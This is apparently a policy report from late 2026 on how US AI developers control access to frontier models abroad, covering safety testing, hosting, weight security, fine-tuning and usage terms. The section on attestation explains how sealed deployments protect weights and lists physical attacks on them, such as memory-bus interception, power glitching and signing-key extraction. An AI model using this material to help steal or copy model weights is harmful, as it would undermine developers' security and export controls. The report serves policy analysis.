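GPT-6 Astra also came out in stages. OpenAI began with a limited set of organisations on 3 September and planned to add paying ChatGPT subscribers and API customers within days. The public version refuses advanced cybersecurity requests. In its launch announcement, OpenAI said it would expand access and offer less restrictive cyber safeguards through a programme called Daybreak. A foreign bank that subscribes to Astra may therefore have OpenAI's newest model without the cybersecurity abilities its security team most wants.

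By November, OpenAI also had a model called GPT-6 Cyber. A headline linked in Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* describes it as able to find and exploit security flaws.

### Early access for testers and access for users

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models, often before release, under voluntary arrangements with their developers. It tries to find out how dangerous a model is and whether its safeguards work, and reports the results while the developer can still fix problems. An operational user, by contrast, gets a finished version for daily work, such as scanning a hospital's software.

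Early testing and practical use are separate kinds of access, and a country that has one may not have the other. Through early testing, the British government learns what attackers may soon be able to do, but the National Health Service doesn't get a tool for repairing its systems. Samsung can scan its code with Mythos but has no say in whether the model is safe to release.

In September, Anthropic left the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) out of its testing of Mythos 5.1. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, and Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, both reported that this was the first time Anthropic had excluded the institute. Anthropic explained that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations", so it apparently applied a limit on customers to a government tester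 as well.

Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint. A senior official told Politico that the US government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before sharing the models with partners, and said "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard. The news broke while Prime Minister Andy Burnham was in New York proposing a leading role for AISI in international AI safety.

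The White House had a serious reason for wanting to go first, because a model that finds flaws in widely used software will also find them in American systems, and each additional organisation that holds the results might leak them. But British hospitals use much of the same software, and British officials would learn of the danger later than American ones. AISI might also find problems that American testers missed.

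A request to wait can easily end up excluding AISI. The voluntary US review that President Trump set up in June can last 30 days. If American testers use most of that time and the developer wants to launch immediately afterwards, AISI gets a few days with the model or none. AISI would have a useful role only if the developer delayed its launch or Washington finished early.

The institute kept some access even in September. Its director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the gap in a letter to a parliamentary committee but noted that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. If the White House official described the policy correctly, the US government had presumably reviewed Astra first.

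Anthropic let AISI test its next Mythos model, reversing the earlier exclusion. Help Net Security lists AISI, Frontier Design and METR, an American research organisation, as having tested the model underlying Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before its release on 9 November. AISI must have received it by early November, and probably in October, since such tests take time. The reversal doesn't prove that the White House withdrew its request, because American testers may have finished first. Britain's access still depends on voluntary arrangements, which a developer can suspend without breaking any law.

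### The companies' own limits

Developers also refuse customers whom US law would let them serve. Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a list of countries they serve, and neither list has included China or Russia. In July 2024, OpenAI began blocking API traffic from places outside its list.

A company can get around a list of supported countries by opening a subsidiary in one of them. In September 2025, Anthropic therefore barred organisations more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in places it doesn't support, wherever those organisations operate. It argued that Chinese law could compel such companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. Under this policy, a Dutch robotics company owned by a Shenzhen group can't use Claude, even if all its employees are Dutch. The partner country's government has no say in this, although the company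 pays taxes and employs people there.

The third limit is identity verification, which OpenAI introduced in April 2025 for organisations that wanted to use some of its most advanced models through the API. Someone from the organisation has to show a government-issued identity document from a supported country, and each document can verify only one organisation every 90 days.

The cybersecurity programmes add conditions on who may have access. OpenAI lets a customer share its trusted access only with its own personnel, who may not help sanctioned entities. This could inconvenience a Portuguese bank that pays an outside firm to monitor its network, because the bank's approval wouldn't cover the firm. Anthropic lets organisations on its API or Enterprise plan apply for any tier, but limits individuals and customers on its smaller plans to Defense Access.

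These checks protect against misuse, but they also identify Anthropic's foreign Mythos customers, so the company could probably apply another order like the one in June to those customers alone.

### Who could use which model

| Model | Version or form of access | Permitted users | Who decided | Date in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Restricted model with no public version | About 50 partners, then about 150 more in over 15 countries; most names secret | Anthropic, in consultation with the US government | April; expanded 2 June |
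| Fable 5 | Public version with strict filters | The public, except during the June suspension | Anthropic; Commerce ordered the restriction and lifted it | 9 June; restored 1 July |
| Mythos 5 | Fewer safeguards | Selected partners at first; after the suspension, more than 100 US organisations | Anthropic, then Commerce | 9 June; partly restored from 26 June |
| Mythos 5 | Inside Claude Security | Customers of that product | Anthropic | 21 August |
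| GPT-5.6 | First release | Vetted partners; names not published | OpenAI, at the US government's request | June |
| GPT-6 Astra | Early access for testing | AISI, among others | OpenAI | Before 3 September |
| GPT-6 Astra | Version that refuses advanced cyber requests | A limited set of organisations, then paying customers | OpenAI | From 3 September |
| Mythos 5.1 | Fewer safeguards | Certain US organisations | Anthropic | 1 September |
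| Mythos 5.1 | Three tiers of safeguards | Approved applicants; names mostly secret | Anthropic, with the US government for the top tier | 6 October |
| Mythos 5.2 | Early access for testing | AISI, Frontier Design and METR | Anthropic | Before 9 November |
| Mythos 5.2 | Fewer safeguards | Verified organisations in cybersecurity and the life sciences | Anthropic, with the US government for the top cybersecurity tier | 9 November |
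| Mythos 5.2 | AWS GovCloud (US) | Verified US public-sector security teams | Anthropic and Amazon | 30 November |

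## Do US companies run closed models inside partner countries?

US companies do run closed models inside partner countries, but in fewer places than they have announced. Since August 2025, Google has sold a version of its Gemini models that runs on a customer's premises without an internet connection, and government agencies in Singapore were among the first to adopt it. Most other closed US models abroad run in data centres that a US cloud company controls. OpenAI announced dedicated sites in the Emirates, Norway and Britain, but in April 2026 it paused the British one and dropped its plan to rent directly at the Norwegian one.

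In such arrangements, the weights may be stored a few metres from the officials who use the model, but the officials still can't copy them. Whether they could keep using the model after a dispute with the US government depends on who runs the machines and who controls the encryption keys.

### Three ways to host weights abroad

The most common arrangement is a cloud region, a group of data centres that a company such as Amazon or Microsoft runs as one unit, for example in Frankfurt or Sydney. According to IFP, American companies directly operated more than a quarter of the AI data centres outside the United States in 2025.

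In the second arrangement, a local company builds a data centre largely for one US developer, and the developer or its cloud partner runs the machines. The third is a sealed deployment, with no connection to the provider, that a defence ministry might keep on its own premises.

| | US cloud region abroad | Local data centre for a US developer | Sealed, disconnected deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the building | The cloud company or its landlord | Usually a local company | The customer or its contractor |
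| Who operates the machines | The cloud company | The developer or its cloud partner | The customer, a contractor or vetted vendor staff |
| Who holds the keys to the customer's data | The cloud company, or the customer if it arranges this | Depends on the contract | The customer |
| Who controls the keys to the weights | The developer or the cloud company | The developer or its cloud partner | The vendor, which sets the terms on which the machine can use them |
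| What happens if the provider or Washington withdraws | Service can stop at once | Service can stop at once, but the building remains | The model can keep running until a key expires or the hardware fails, without updates |

The two rows about keys are easy to confuse. When a cloud company promises customers can hold their own encryption keys, it usually means the keys to their stored data. A Danish hospital with those keys can make its patient records unreadable to the cloud company, but it can't use them to run the model after the company leaves.

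Under the second arrangement, if a US developer withdrew from a data centre in Abu Dhabi, the local owner would still have the building and the power supply. If it also owned the chips, it could run an open-weight model on them instead, though it would need its own engineers to do so.

A sealed deployment survives a withdrawal best, but its failed chips still need replacing and its software still needs security fixes. The US government could forbid the vendor to help with either, even if it had no way to access the machine.

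### How a chip proves its state before it gets the key

A vendor that sells a sealed deployment has to let the customer use the model without letting them copy its weights. Encrypting the weights on disk only partly protects them, because the chips have to decrypt them to run the model. Confidential computing protects the decrypted weights by keeping them in memory that the machine's own administrators can't read.

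The vendor also needs to know that it is sending the key to a genuine chip running approved software, and not to a copying program that imitates one. The procedure for checking this is called remote attestation. Suppose an American developer has delivered an encrypted model to the Estonian defence ministry. The details vary between products, but the steps are roughly these:

1. The chip's manufacturer has built a secret signing key into the chip and issued a certificate for the matching public key. Anyone can use the certificate to check a signature, but only that chip can produce one.
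2. When the machine starts, the hardware computes a fingerprint of the chip's internal software and settings. If somebody has changed even one character, the fingerprint comes out differently.
3. The developer's key server sends the machine a random number. The chip has to include it in its reply, so nobody can record an honest reply today and replay it next month from a machine they have tampered with.
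4. The chip signs a report that contains the fingerprint and the random number. The machine's main processor produces a similar report on the program that will handle the weights. That program also creates a fresh pair of keys and ties the public one to the report, while the private one stays in protected memory.
5. The key server checks the signatures against the manufacturers' certificates, makes sure that no manufacturer has cancelled them, and compares the fingerprints with its list of approved versions.
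6. If everything matches, the server encrypts the key to the weights with the fresh public key. Only the program in protected memory can open it. The program decrypts the weights there, and the model starts answering questions.

If the ministry's administrator installs software modified to copy the weights to a USB stick, the fingerprint in the main processor's report at step 4 changes, and the server refuses at step 5. The ministry then has only unreadable data, 2.8 terabytes of it if the model is the size of Kimi K3.

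The location of the key server affects how easily the developer can cut off the customer. If the server is in California and the machine must fetch the key from it after every restart, the developer can disable the model by withholding the key. A fully disconnected machine can't reach an outside server, so the vendor has to put a key server inside the building or send a technician to load the key. Even then, the vendor can issue keys that expire after, say, six months. A ministry that wants protection against a cut-off should therefore read the clause on key renewal at least as carefully as the one on data protection.

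The same protected memory can hide the customer's documents from the company operating the machines, which is why IFP recommended it for export packages, but it doesn't make the vendor release the key.

### What the machine's owner might still attempt

Attestation works well against attacks over a network, but less well against someone who has the machine itself and as much time as they like. An owner might try to intercept data passing between the processor and its memory, disturb the chip's power supply so that it skips a check, or infer secrets from how much electricity it uses. They might also look for a flaw in the approved software, which would still pass attestation.

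Extracting the signing key from step 1 would do the most damage, because an attacker could use it to forge the reports. In October 2025, academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail that did this to recent Intel and AMD server processors with equipment costing less than $1,000. Nvidia's protection for its AI chips relies on the processor beside them, so the researchers could undermine that too. Chip companies generally say they don't promise that their products will stop this kind of physical attack.

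Vendors therefore add ordinary precautions, such as tamper-detecting cases, cameras, inspections and contracts with penalties. For many partners, the contract probably matters most. The Estonian ministry has little reason to steal a model from a company and a country it depends on. The vendor has more reason to worry about a foreign intelligence service recruiting one of the ministry's technicians.

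### RAND's five security levels

Nevo, Karpur and colleagues provided the usual yardstick for such threats in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report for RAND, a US research organisation. They define five security levels by the strongest attacker that a system can probably resist:

- SL1: amateurs
- SL2: professional hackers looking for easy targets
- SL3: organised criminal groups and insiders
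- SL4: routine operations by the most capable states
- SL5: those states' top-priority operations

Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* summarises a report co-written by the security company's chief executive. The report identifies 38 distinct ways to attack weights and estimates which attackers could carry out each one. A system has to withstand the whole range of attacks, so confidential computing alone doesn't bring a deployment up to any particular security level. For example, a well-protected chip doesn't help much if a technician can walk out with an unencrypted backup. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says AI developers sometimes still store weights on researchers' own laptops.

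In May 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published the first version of a detailed standard for the top level, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. It is meant to stop attackers with expertise "years ahead of the public state of the art". According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, SL5 has to cover physical attacks, insiders and the supply chain as well as hacking. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo calls for a national effort to reach SL5, so he evidently thinks American developers are still some way from it, even in the United States.

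RAND's security levels apply fairly well to a cloud region abroad, because the American company controls the premises and can protect them much as it would in the United States, though it has to hire and vet staff locally. In a data centre rented from a local landlord, security also depends on people the developer didn't choose.

In a sealed deployment, the customer is inside the security perimeter. A small ally may be unable to break into the hardware, but its ministry is still a likely target for Russian or Chinese intelligence, so the deployment needs SL4 or SL5 security. A larger partner with a strong intelligence service might be able to mount an SL4 attack on a machine on its own premises, so the vendor has to rely partly on trust.

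The AI Diffusion Rule would have set minimum legal requirements for storing the most capable weights abroad. Since its repeal, developers mostly decide for themselves how much risk to accept. A cautious developer can limit its losses by putting only older or smaller models in places it can't fully secure, which may be one reason partners rarely receive the newest models in sealed form.

### Google's disconnected Gemini

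Google Distributed Cloud consists of servers and software that customers install on their own premises. The connected version keeps a link to Google, while the air-gapped version has no link to the internet or to Google's public cloud. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported on 27 August 2025 that Gemini had become generally available on the air-gapped version and was in preview (a trial release) on the connected one.

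Singapore is the clearest case of a partner government adopting the disconnected Gemini. In its Chinese-language announcement, Google named three Singaporean agencies among the customers that had given early feedback: the Centre for Strategic Infocomm Technologies (part of the defence ministry), GovTech (the government technology agency), and the Home Team Science and Technology Agency (which serves the police and other home affairs services).

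The public evidence for NATO is more limited. Google Cloud (2025) announced in November 2025 that the alliance's communications agency had bought the air-gapped system for its Joint Analysis, Training and Education Centre, which will use it for classified work. Google promised NATO "cutting-edge AI capabilities" but named no Gemini model or version. It also said the system would be installed in the coming months, so the announcement doesn't show that it was running.

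Computer Weekly's *Google wins multimillion-pound contract to supply sovereign cloud services to Nato* reports that Britain's Ministry of Defence had signed a similar deal several months earlier. In Germany, the company that runs the armed forces' computer systems agreed in May 2025 to build two physically separate Google installations by the end of 2027. Both countries have bought a platform that can host a closed model, but the purchases are not evidence that soldiers or officials are using Gemini on it.

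Google's announcements don't give version numbers, so it is hard to tell how far these customers are behind the newest models. In a later post, Google Cloud offered "the latest Gemini Flash models" in preview to connected customers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips. It also mentioned its existing support for air-gapped customers, but didn't say whether they had the same version. Flash is Google's line of faster and cheaper models, so even the latest Flash model wouldn't be Google's strongest.

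The US government's experience gives a rough idea of the possible delay. Microsoft made GPT-4 available to American intelligence agencies on an isolated network in May 2024, 14 months after OpenAI released the model to the public. That was an early attempt, and vendors have presumably become faster. But each new version still has to pass the customer's security checks and be physically brought on site.

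Anthropic has also deployed Claude on isolated networks, at least for the US government. In early April 2026, Claude was the only frontier model running on the Pentagon's classified systems, according to The Standard's *AI giant Anthropic says 'exploring' Australia data centre investments*, although Anthropic and the Pentagon were by then in dispute. Anthropic doesn't appear to have announced a similar deployment for a foreign military.

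### Sovereign clouds and data residency

Microsoft and Amazon sell several services labeled "sovereign", which differ mainly in how much of the operation they move out of American control.

Amazon opened its European Sovereign Cloud in Brandenburg in January 2026. It is separate from Amazon's other regions, and staff who live in the EU run it through German companies. Amazon says it designed the service to keep working even if it lost its connection to the rest of the world, and that the European staff have access to a copy of the source code they would need to maintain it. Amazon has done more than most providers to address the fear of a cut-off. But its US parent company still owns the German companies, and nobody has tested what their managers would do if an American order conflicted with a European one.

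Microsoft adds controls to its ordinary European cloud regions, supplies software that customers can run in their own buildings, and licenses its technology to national operators such as Bleu in France and Delos Cloud in Germany, a subsidiary of the software company SAP. In September 2025, SAP and OpenAI announced plans to offer OpenAI's models to the German public sector through Delos from 2026. German ministries would then access the models through a German company, but that company would still need OpenAI's models and Microsoft's software.

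In June 2025, a legal director of Microsoft France told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee that data on French citizens would never go to the US authorities without France's consent. Local storage also doesn't prevent Microsoft from cutting off service, as it did to an Israeli defence unit that had data in the Netherlands.

A customer can't tell from any of these labels which models it will get. A sovereign cloud is a separate installation, so a model on sale in Amazon's ordinary Frankfurt region may reach the sovereign cloud in Brandenburg later or not at all. A government has to check the list of models for the specific service it is buying, because the company's general catalogue may include models that the service doesn't offer.

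Data residency, a promise to keep a customer's data in a particular country or region, is similarly misunderstood because it often covers only stored data. For example, Microsoft's "global" option for some OpenAI models stores the customer's data in the chosen geography but may process each request in any region that hosts the model. A French hospital could therefore store all its records in Paris but have them summarised in a Texas data centre. Microsoft also sells options that keep processing inside the EU or in one region, but it tends to release new models under the global option first.

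A customer that needs the model itself to run locally should make sure the contract specifies where the provider processes requests, including when the local machines are busy or fail. It should also ask whether engineers in other countries can see the data when they fix a fault.

### OpenAI's country programme

OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries in May 2025 for governments that want AI capacity on their own territory. In coordination with the US government, OpenAI offers to help build data centres in each country and to provide its citizens with a customised ChatGPT.

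OpenAI retains control of its models at these sites. In its security policy for the programme, OpenAI says that no person or organisation will get access to its models or information systems "without our direct approval", and that it will continuously monitor everyone with access. It also plans reviews before deployment, because some advanced models may pose risks that it considers incompatible with certain arrangements. A country that hosts an OpenAI data centre might therefore not get the newest model there.

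The first such project was in the United Arab Emirates. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* lists the Emirati company G42, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank as partners. Under the original plan, G42 would build a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi, and OpenAI and Oracle would operate it. The first 200 megawatts were due in 2026. The cluster is part of a larger campus that could eventually use a quarter as much power as the whole country does now, according to Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*.

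El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* reports that this first phase was almost finished, and quotes an executive at a state-owned AI company as saying that work "never stopped" during the war in the Gulf. Iranian drones had attacked Amazon's data centres in the Emirates and Bahrain soon after the fighting began. Hosting its own AI makes a country less dependent on distant servers, but it must then defend large data centres that are vulnerable to fire.

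OpenAI, the data centre company Nscale and the Norwegian group Aker announced a site near Narvik, Norway, in July 2025, with 100,000 Nvidia chips due by the end of 2026. ITPro's *Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?* reports that Nscale instead agreed in April 2026 to install more than 30,000 chips for Microsoft to rent from 2027. OpenAI said it was going ahead in Norway and would use computing power there through Microsoft.

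OpenAI may see little difference, since it already rents from Microsoft elsewhere. But for Norway, the site is now closer to an ordinary American cloud region, with one more company that can refuse service. OpenAI's use of chips in Narvik also doesn't mean that it processes Norwegian requests there. It could just as well be using them for requests from Germany.

OpenAI paused its Stargate UK project in April 2026, citing energy costs and regulation, according to ITPro's *OpenAI hits the brakes on Stargate UK infrastructure project*. The project, also with Nscale, was planned to start with about 8,000 chips and possibly grow to more than 30,000. OpenAI said it would still honour its agreement to help bring frontier AI into British public services. British officials can therefore use OpenAI's models without Stargate UK, but only through hosted access.

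Google was reportedly ready to rent the capacity that OpenAI had given up. In October, Microsoft reportedly withdrew as the main tenant of another Nscale data centre, in Essex (Dina, 2026, *Microsoft reportedly quits Nscale’s UK data centre before IPO*, citing the Telegraph). American tenants move in and out for commercial reasons, and a government that has counted a planned data centre as part of its national AI capacity has little say in their decisions.

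IFP also cites a one-gigawatt data centre that Microsoft and G42 planned in Kenya, which has reportedly stalled. It recommends that Washington judge its export programme by how soon data centres start operating and how much customers use them, because announced capacity may never be built.

### Anthropic's search for training sites abroad

Most of these projects are for inference. Training a frontier model outside the United States would be a larger step, because the weights would be made in the partner country. Anthropic has been considering this, mainly in Australia.

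In early April 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed a memorandum of understanding with the Australian government. The company said it was exploring investments in data centres and energy across the country. It also advertised for data centre contract specialists in London and Sydney, who would form its first such team outside the United States, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic is building its first data center team outside the US*.

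ServerNews' *Anthropic готова потратить миллиарды долларов на ЦОД в Австралии*, relaying the Australian Financial Review, reports that Anthropic wanted to make Australia its second training base because it was running short of capacity at home. It was looking for about 1.4 gigawatts, while all of Australia's data centres had about 1.5 gigawatts in total at the end of 2025. Head Topics' *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia* describes Australia as one of a handful of countries Anthropic was examining for this purpose.

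Copyright is an obstacle in Australia, where the law doesn't let AI companies train on local works without permission. Anthropic reportedly sought an exemption in return for investing tens of billions of dollars. It also proposed paying into a fund for authors every year. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pushes Australia to Ease Copyright Rules as Investment Plans Grow* (2026) reports that Amodei had discussed the company's plans with Treasurer Jim Chalmers in April. The government had repeatedly said it didn't want to weaken copyright protection for AI.

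In September, Anthropic emerged as the main tenant of the Western Downs Digital Park, a planned campus about 250 kilometres west of Brisbane with 1.44 gigawatts for computing. Kanchwala writes in *Anthropic Secures Huge Deal For Australia AI Data Centre* that the campus will support "AI workloads", a term that covers both training and inference, so Anthropic's first Australian lease doesn't show that the country will get a training centre.

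Even a training centre would mainly bring Australia jobs, tax revenue and some bargaining power, since Washington would have a reason to keep good relations with a country that housed part of its AI industry. Anthropic would own the weights trained there and could move them to the United States as soon as training ended. An order like the one of 12 June would apply to Australians just as that one did when the model was in the United States, because it covered foreign persons "wherever located".

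Training a model abroad also exposes more of Anthropic's knowledge than running a finished model there. A training site may hold source code and experimental results, and its staff may know techniques that would help a rival. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) adapts the five security levels to this kind of knowledge and identifies 44 ways to attack it. Some insights can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen, which confidential computing can't prevent.

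Of nearly 600 public submissions on the data centre project in Western Downs, 595 opposed it or asked for a delay, mostly because of water, electricity, noise, roads and housing, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s Australian data centre overwhelmingly opposed by residents*. On 27 November, the Queensland government barred the regional council from deciding on the project for 60 business days, which pushes the decision into 2027, Exame's *Por que esse estado na Austrália disse não para um data center* (2026) reports. The state may take over the assessment in the meantime. Anthropic's lease depends on the necessary approvals, so Queensland can stop the company from running Claude there, but it has no comparable power to make the company offer Claude to Australians.

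## Can a partner retrain a US model or decide how it is used?

A partner can retrain some closed US models, but mostly the smaller or older ones, and the provider keeps the retrained model on its own servers. As of early December 2026, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had a standard service for tuning its newest models. Providers also decide what customers may use a model for and when to retire old versions.

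A provider can let a customer fine-tune a model on the customer's own examples but still choose which model is used, limit how much the training can change it, set the region where the training happens and shut down the fine-tuned model later. A government told that it "can fine-tune" a model should ask about each of these restrictions.

### Full retraining, adapters and tuning services

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight in the model, so it requires the complete weights file. It also takes far more memory than running the model because, for each weight, the training software typically stores a gradient (which shows how to adjust the weight) and two running averages based on past gradients. Each fine-tuned version is a full-size copy of the model, so a government that wanted separate versions for its tax office, courts and customs service would have to store three copies.

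Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on called an adapter. *LoRA* (2021), the paper that introduced the method, reports that for GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, it can cut the number of trained values by a factor of 10,000 and the memory needed on the chips by a factor of three.

A model keeps most of its weights in large grids of numbers called matrices. Take a matrix that turns 8,192 incoming numbers into 8,192 outgoing ones. The number of weights in it is:

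8,192 × 8,192 = 67,108,864

A rank-16 adapter puts two thin matrices beside this one. The first reduces the 8,192 incoming numbers to 16, and the second expands those 16 back to 8,192, which the software adds to the original output. By the formula in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023), the adapter's size is its rank multiplied by the sum of inputs and outputs:

16 × (8,192 + 8,192) = 262,144

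That is about 0.4 per cent of the original matrix. Everything the adapter contributes has to pass through those 16 numbers, so it can shift the model's behaviour but has limited capacity for new material. In the *LoRA* paper's tests, adapters matched or outperformed full fine-tuning, but the largest model tested was GPT-3 and the tasks were fairly ordinary. Those results don't show that an adapter could make a model competent in a language it can barely process.

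An adapter is also useless without the model it belongs to, so a ministry couldn't run an adapter trained on its own data even if Google handed it over.

The third option is a provider's tuning service, which usually trains an adapter for the customer. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* recommends at least 100 to 500 sample requests with good answers. The customer also picks the adapter's size, and a larger one can learn more complex tasks but needs more data and time.

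Google also offers reinforcement fine-tuning, in which the customer supplies a way of scoring answers instead of example answers. This suits tasks where an answer is easier to check than to write, such as legal drafting, where the customer can check whether the cited articles exist. For recent Gemini models, requests to the tuned version cost 1.5 times the normal price, according to Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models*.

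### Languages, laws and secrets

Tuning works best when the model already has the ability and needs to apply it in a particular way. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* recommends it for classification, nuanced translation, answers in a fixed format, and cases where the model fails to follow instructions. The gains on a narrow task can be large. AWS News' *Customize Amazon Nova models with Amazon Bedrock fine-tuning* (2026) describes how Amazon raised the score of Nova Micro, one of its small models, from 41.4 to about 97 per cent. Amazon chose the example and sells the service, so other customers shouldn't expect the same jump, but an agency that sorts letters into 30 categories might see a similar gain.

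How well a model can be tuned for a national language depends largely on how much of that language was in its original training data. A person familiar with OpenAI's methods told Semafor that the company can tune a model for a local dialect with subtle changes that make better use of language samples already in the training data. This should help with Danish legal prose, since Danish text is plentiful. It would probably help much less with Greenlandic, which has only about 50,000 speakers.

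A legal system is harder to teach, because much of the work depends on facts. Tuning is more reliable for teaching a model to write like an Estonian court than for teaching it Estonian law. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman et al., 2024) found that a model learned unfamiliar facts more slowly than familiar ones, and that as it learned them, it became more likely to give wrong answers to questions it could previously answer. Laws also change. If parliament amends the tax code in June, a model tuned in March still reflects the old version, so the tax office would do better to have software look up the current text and include it in each request.

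Tuning a model on classified documents would cause a problem even if a ministry did it in its own building, because models sometimes repeat passages from their training data. Everyone who can query the tuned model may need clearance for the most sensitive document used to tune it. A search system can check each user's clearance before it fetches a document, but there is no comparable way to restrict a user to part of a model's weights.

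### Which current models can customers tune?

| Provider | What customers can tune | The newest models | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 models | Not in the tuning service | Existing customers only; closes to new jobs on 6 January 2027 |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash, 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Flash-Lite | Recent Flash models yes; Gemini 4 apparently not | Training runs in the US or the EU |
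| Anthropic | Formerly Claude 3 Haiku, through Amazon | No | No current Claude model on Amazon's list |
| Amazon | Several Nova models, including Nova 2 Lite | Some | Training of Nova models in one US region |
| Microsoft | Some OpenAI and open-weight models | Unclear for GPT-6 | Tuned versions have their own retirement dates |

OpenAI is ending its fine-tuning service. According to OpenAI, organisations that had never tuned a model lost access to fine-tuning on 7 May 2026, and those that hadn't used a tuned model in the previous 60 days lost it on 2 July. The remaining customers can start new jobs until 6 January 2027. In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a thread on the company's forum, one developer asked whether this meant they had wasted their money. Tuned models shut down when their base model does, and GPT-4.1 shuts down on 14 January, so an agency that finished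 tuning it on 5 January could use the result for nine days.

Anthropic's fine-tuning offer was always small. In November 2024, Amazon made tuning generally available for Claude 3 Haiku, then Anthropic's most compact model. AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) described Bedrock, Amazon's service for hosting AI models, as the only fully managed place to tune it. Haiku was still the only Claude model listed in the July 2026 version of AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*, and customers could tune it only in Oregon. That entry was already out of date. AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* shows that Amazon moved Haiku to "Legacy" status in Oregon in March, which rules out new tuning jobs, and withdrew the model in September.

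Google goes furthest in letting customers tune a recent model. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* announced in late 2026 that tuning for Gemini 3.8 Flash was generally available. But customers who tune one of Google's stronger models can be left without a successor they can tune. In a forum post, *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*, a customer described running a service on a tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google was due to shut down on 17 June 2026. At the time, no Gemini 3 model was open to tuning. The release notes show that tuning for 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Flash-Lite arrived in preview only after 18 June.

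An Australian agency would have to send its training examples to the US or the EU to tune Gemini, and to Virginia to tune Amazon's Nova. If its data may not leave Australia, it can't tune either model, even if both companies have data centres in Sydney.

Providers probably have two reasons for not offering tuning on their best models. Newer models follow written instructions better, so fewer customers need tuning. Tuning can also weaken safeguards, which matters more when a model can find flaws in other people's software. A large government may still be able to privately negotiate terms that providers don't offer publicly.

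### A ChatGPT for the Emirates

The United Arab Emirates has apparently tried to have a US model customized. *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026) reported in February that OpenAI was working with the Emirati company G42 on a version of ChatGPT for the country's government. It would be fluent in the local Arabic dialect and might restrict some content. A person who worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's. OpenAI would keep offering its global version in the Emirates, adjusted where local law prohibits certain content.

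OpenAI planned to adapt an existing model because training a separate one would have cost too much. The parties were still working out the details, and the report doesn't establish that they finished the model or that officials use it.

Albergotti doesn't mention who would own the adapted weights. OpenAI's security policy for its country programme forbids access to its models without its approval, so OpenAI presumably meant to keep the weights. Even if a contract gave G42 ownership of the changes, they might be of little use to it. If the changes took the form of an adapter, G42 would still need OpenAI's model to use them. If OpenAI adjusted the whole model, it couldn't hand over the Emirati changes without handing over nearly everything it wants to protect. For a government in this position, owning the adaptation matters less than whether and for how long it can keep running the adapted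 model, and whether it gets its training examples back to use on another model.

The arrangement also carries a political risk for other countries. A government may like having a model tuned to its own line, but its opposition and courts will have trouble finding out what the tuning changed, because only OpenAI could compare the tuned weights with the originals. Everyone else would have to put the same questions to both versions and look for differences.

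The US government has a specially adapted model, Claude Gov, which Anthropic developed for national security work. It refuses fewer requests than the public versions. No partner country is known to have received it.

### What customers may do with the answers

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic generally forbid customers to use their models' answers to train competing models. This matters to countries that want a national model, because good training examples in smaller languages are scarce and a leading US model can write them cheaply. If Greece had GPT-6 write 50,000 questions and answers in Greek and trained a national chatbot on them, it would probably break OpenAI's terms. A small program trained on GPT-6's answers to sort Greek tax letters would be much less likely to count as a competitor. The boundary is vague, and the provider can close the account long before a court rules on it.

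Some providers sell limited permission to train other models on their models' answers. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* describes a service for distilling a larger model into a smaller open one. A partner that wants to train on a US model's answers should get the provider's explicit consent first.

Usage policies also limit what a customer may ask a model to do, and the companies have loosened them for military work. In January 2024, OpenAI dropped its general ban on military uses but kept a ban on developing weapons. In February 2025, Google withdrew a pledge not to build AI for weapons or certain kinds of surveillance. Anthropic began making exceptions for selected government agencies in 2024, such as allowing them to analyse foreign intelligence. A foreign ministry therefore can't tell from the public policy alone what it would be allowed to do,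 since another government may have negotiated better terms.

A provider can enforce these limits through the contract or by training the model to refuse certain requests. The parties can renegotiate the contract quickly, but the model will keep refusing until the developer supplies a different version. A ministry that wants help with targeting or interrogation transcripts therefore has to test whether the model will do the work, even if the contract permits it.

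### Old versions disappear

Hosted customers also can't keep using a model version after the provider retires it. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. On 30 September 2026 it announced that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it switched the model off on 30 November, 14 months after release. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised variants, but it may retire previews with only two weeks' notice. It also reserves the right to move faster for safety or compliance reasons.

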